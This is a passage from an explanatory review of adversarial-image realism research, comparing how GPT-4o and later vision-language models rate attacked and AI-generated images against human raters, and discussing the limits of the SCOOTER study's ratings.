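A study with 50 participants costs about £215 ($293) per attack. Fazlija and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 vision-language model, could replace the human raters. They gave it a version of the participants' instructions and asked it to rate one image at a time on the same scale. Rating 2,966 images would cost about $4.90.

| Images | GPT-4o's mean rating | People's mean rating | On the correct side of the scale (GPT-4o) |
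|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 0.49 to 1.03 | 95.8% |
| SemAdv | −0.91 | −1.06 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | −1.67 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.50 | −1.69 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | −1.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | −0.52 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −0.63 | −1.16 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o's ordering of the attacks had a rank correlation of 0.77 with people's, higher than any of the metrics above, though this is again based on only six attacks. It detected the four attacks with the crudest changes or the most damaged textures. It failed to detect most of AdvPP's images and rated them positively on average, while people were suspicious of them. If GPT-4o rejects an attack's images, people will probably reject them too, but people still need to check the images it accepts.

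More recent models show the same weakness on generated pictures. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, and used six image generators to imitate them. They tested GPT-5.1, two Gemini 3 models and Qwen3-VL. None of the four called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the hardest generator's pictures. The 136 human participants detected 48.5% of those pictures, but also called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. The models tended to make the same mistakes, and their errors were largely unrelated to people's. Averaging several models would therefore not make them a better substitute for human raters.

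*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses several models as a jury to judge photographs altered to show different environmental conditions. One of the models, Gemini, accepted 99.4% of the real images and 43.8% of the altered ones. No people rated the images, so there is no way to tell whether Gemini accepted too many or too few.

By July 2026 the best models had overtaken people on at least one task. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on real and generated faces. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated face but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as generated. Its d′ was 3.4, compared with about 2.4 for young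 adults. Over six runs with different labelled examples in the prompt, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures, partly because of ordinary variation between runs.

A model that predicts what people notice must also overlook what they overlook, so better detection doesn't make it a better substitute for a human viewer. A model with a d′ of 3.4 will flag many pictures in which people notice nothing wrong. Training tends to widen this difference between models and people. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find local edits by rewarding it for a correct verdict and for marking the right area. That would help to locate an attack's changes, but the reward is the same whether or not a person could have seen them. None of these 2026 studies used adversarial images.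 SCOOTER's published ratings would allow a direct test on such images, and could also be used to train a model on people's answers instead of the true labels.

### How far the ratings apply

The choice of victim model probably made the images look worse. An attack has to change an image more to fool a model trained to resist small changes, and the study used the photographs that this model classified most confidently. Fazlija and colleagues note that NCF's and cAdv's colours were stronger than in the original papers' examples, and suggest the robust victim model as one reason. Their results therefore don't refute claims that the same attacks are hard to notice when they target an ordinary classifier.

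To check whether the results were specific to this victim model, the researchers tested the altered images on four classifiers without robust training. The number of these classifiers an image fooled correlated only weakly with its rating, from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. But all the images had been made to fool the robust model. Finding out how images made to fool an ordinary classifier look to people would require generating new ones and having people rate them.

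The viewers were also prepared to look for edits. The study's title was a question about how well they could detect modified images, half of the images they saw were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The instructions illustrated unusual colouring, greyscale pictures and unnaturally sharp edges as signs of editing, and these closely match the changes NCF, SemAdv and AdvPP make. Someone scrolling past the same images without a warning would object to far fewer of them.

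The participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Average ratings differed somewhat between age groups, but the gap persisted in every group.

The study also has no pixel attack for comparison. The researchers left out the 2021 contest's winning entry because it limits changes to pixel values, which makes it a restricted attack by their definition. SCOOTER therefore can't test whether changes that stay near the natural-image manifold are harder to see than ordinary adversarial noise.
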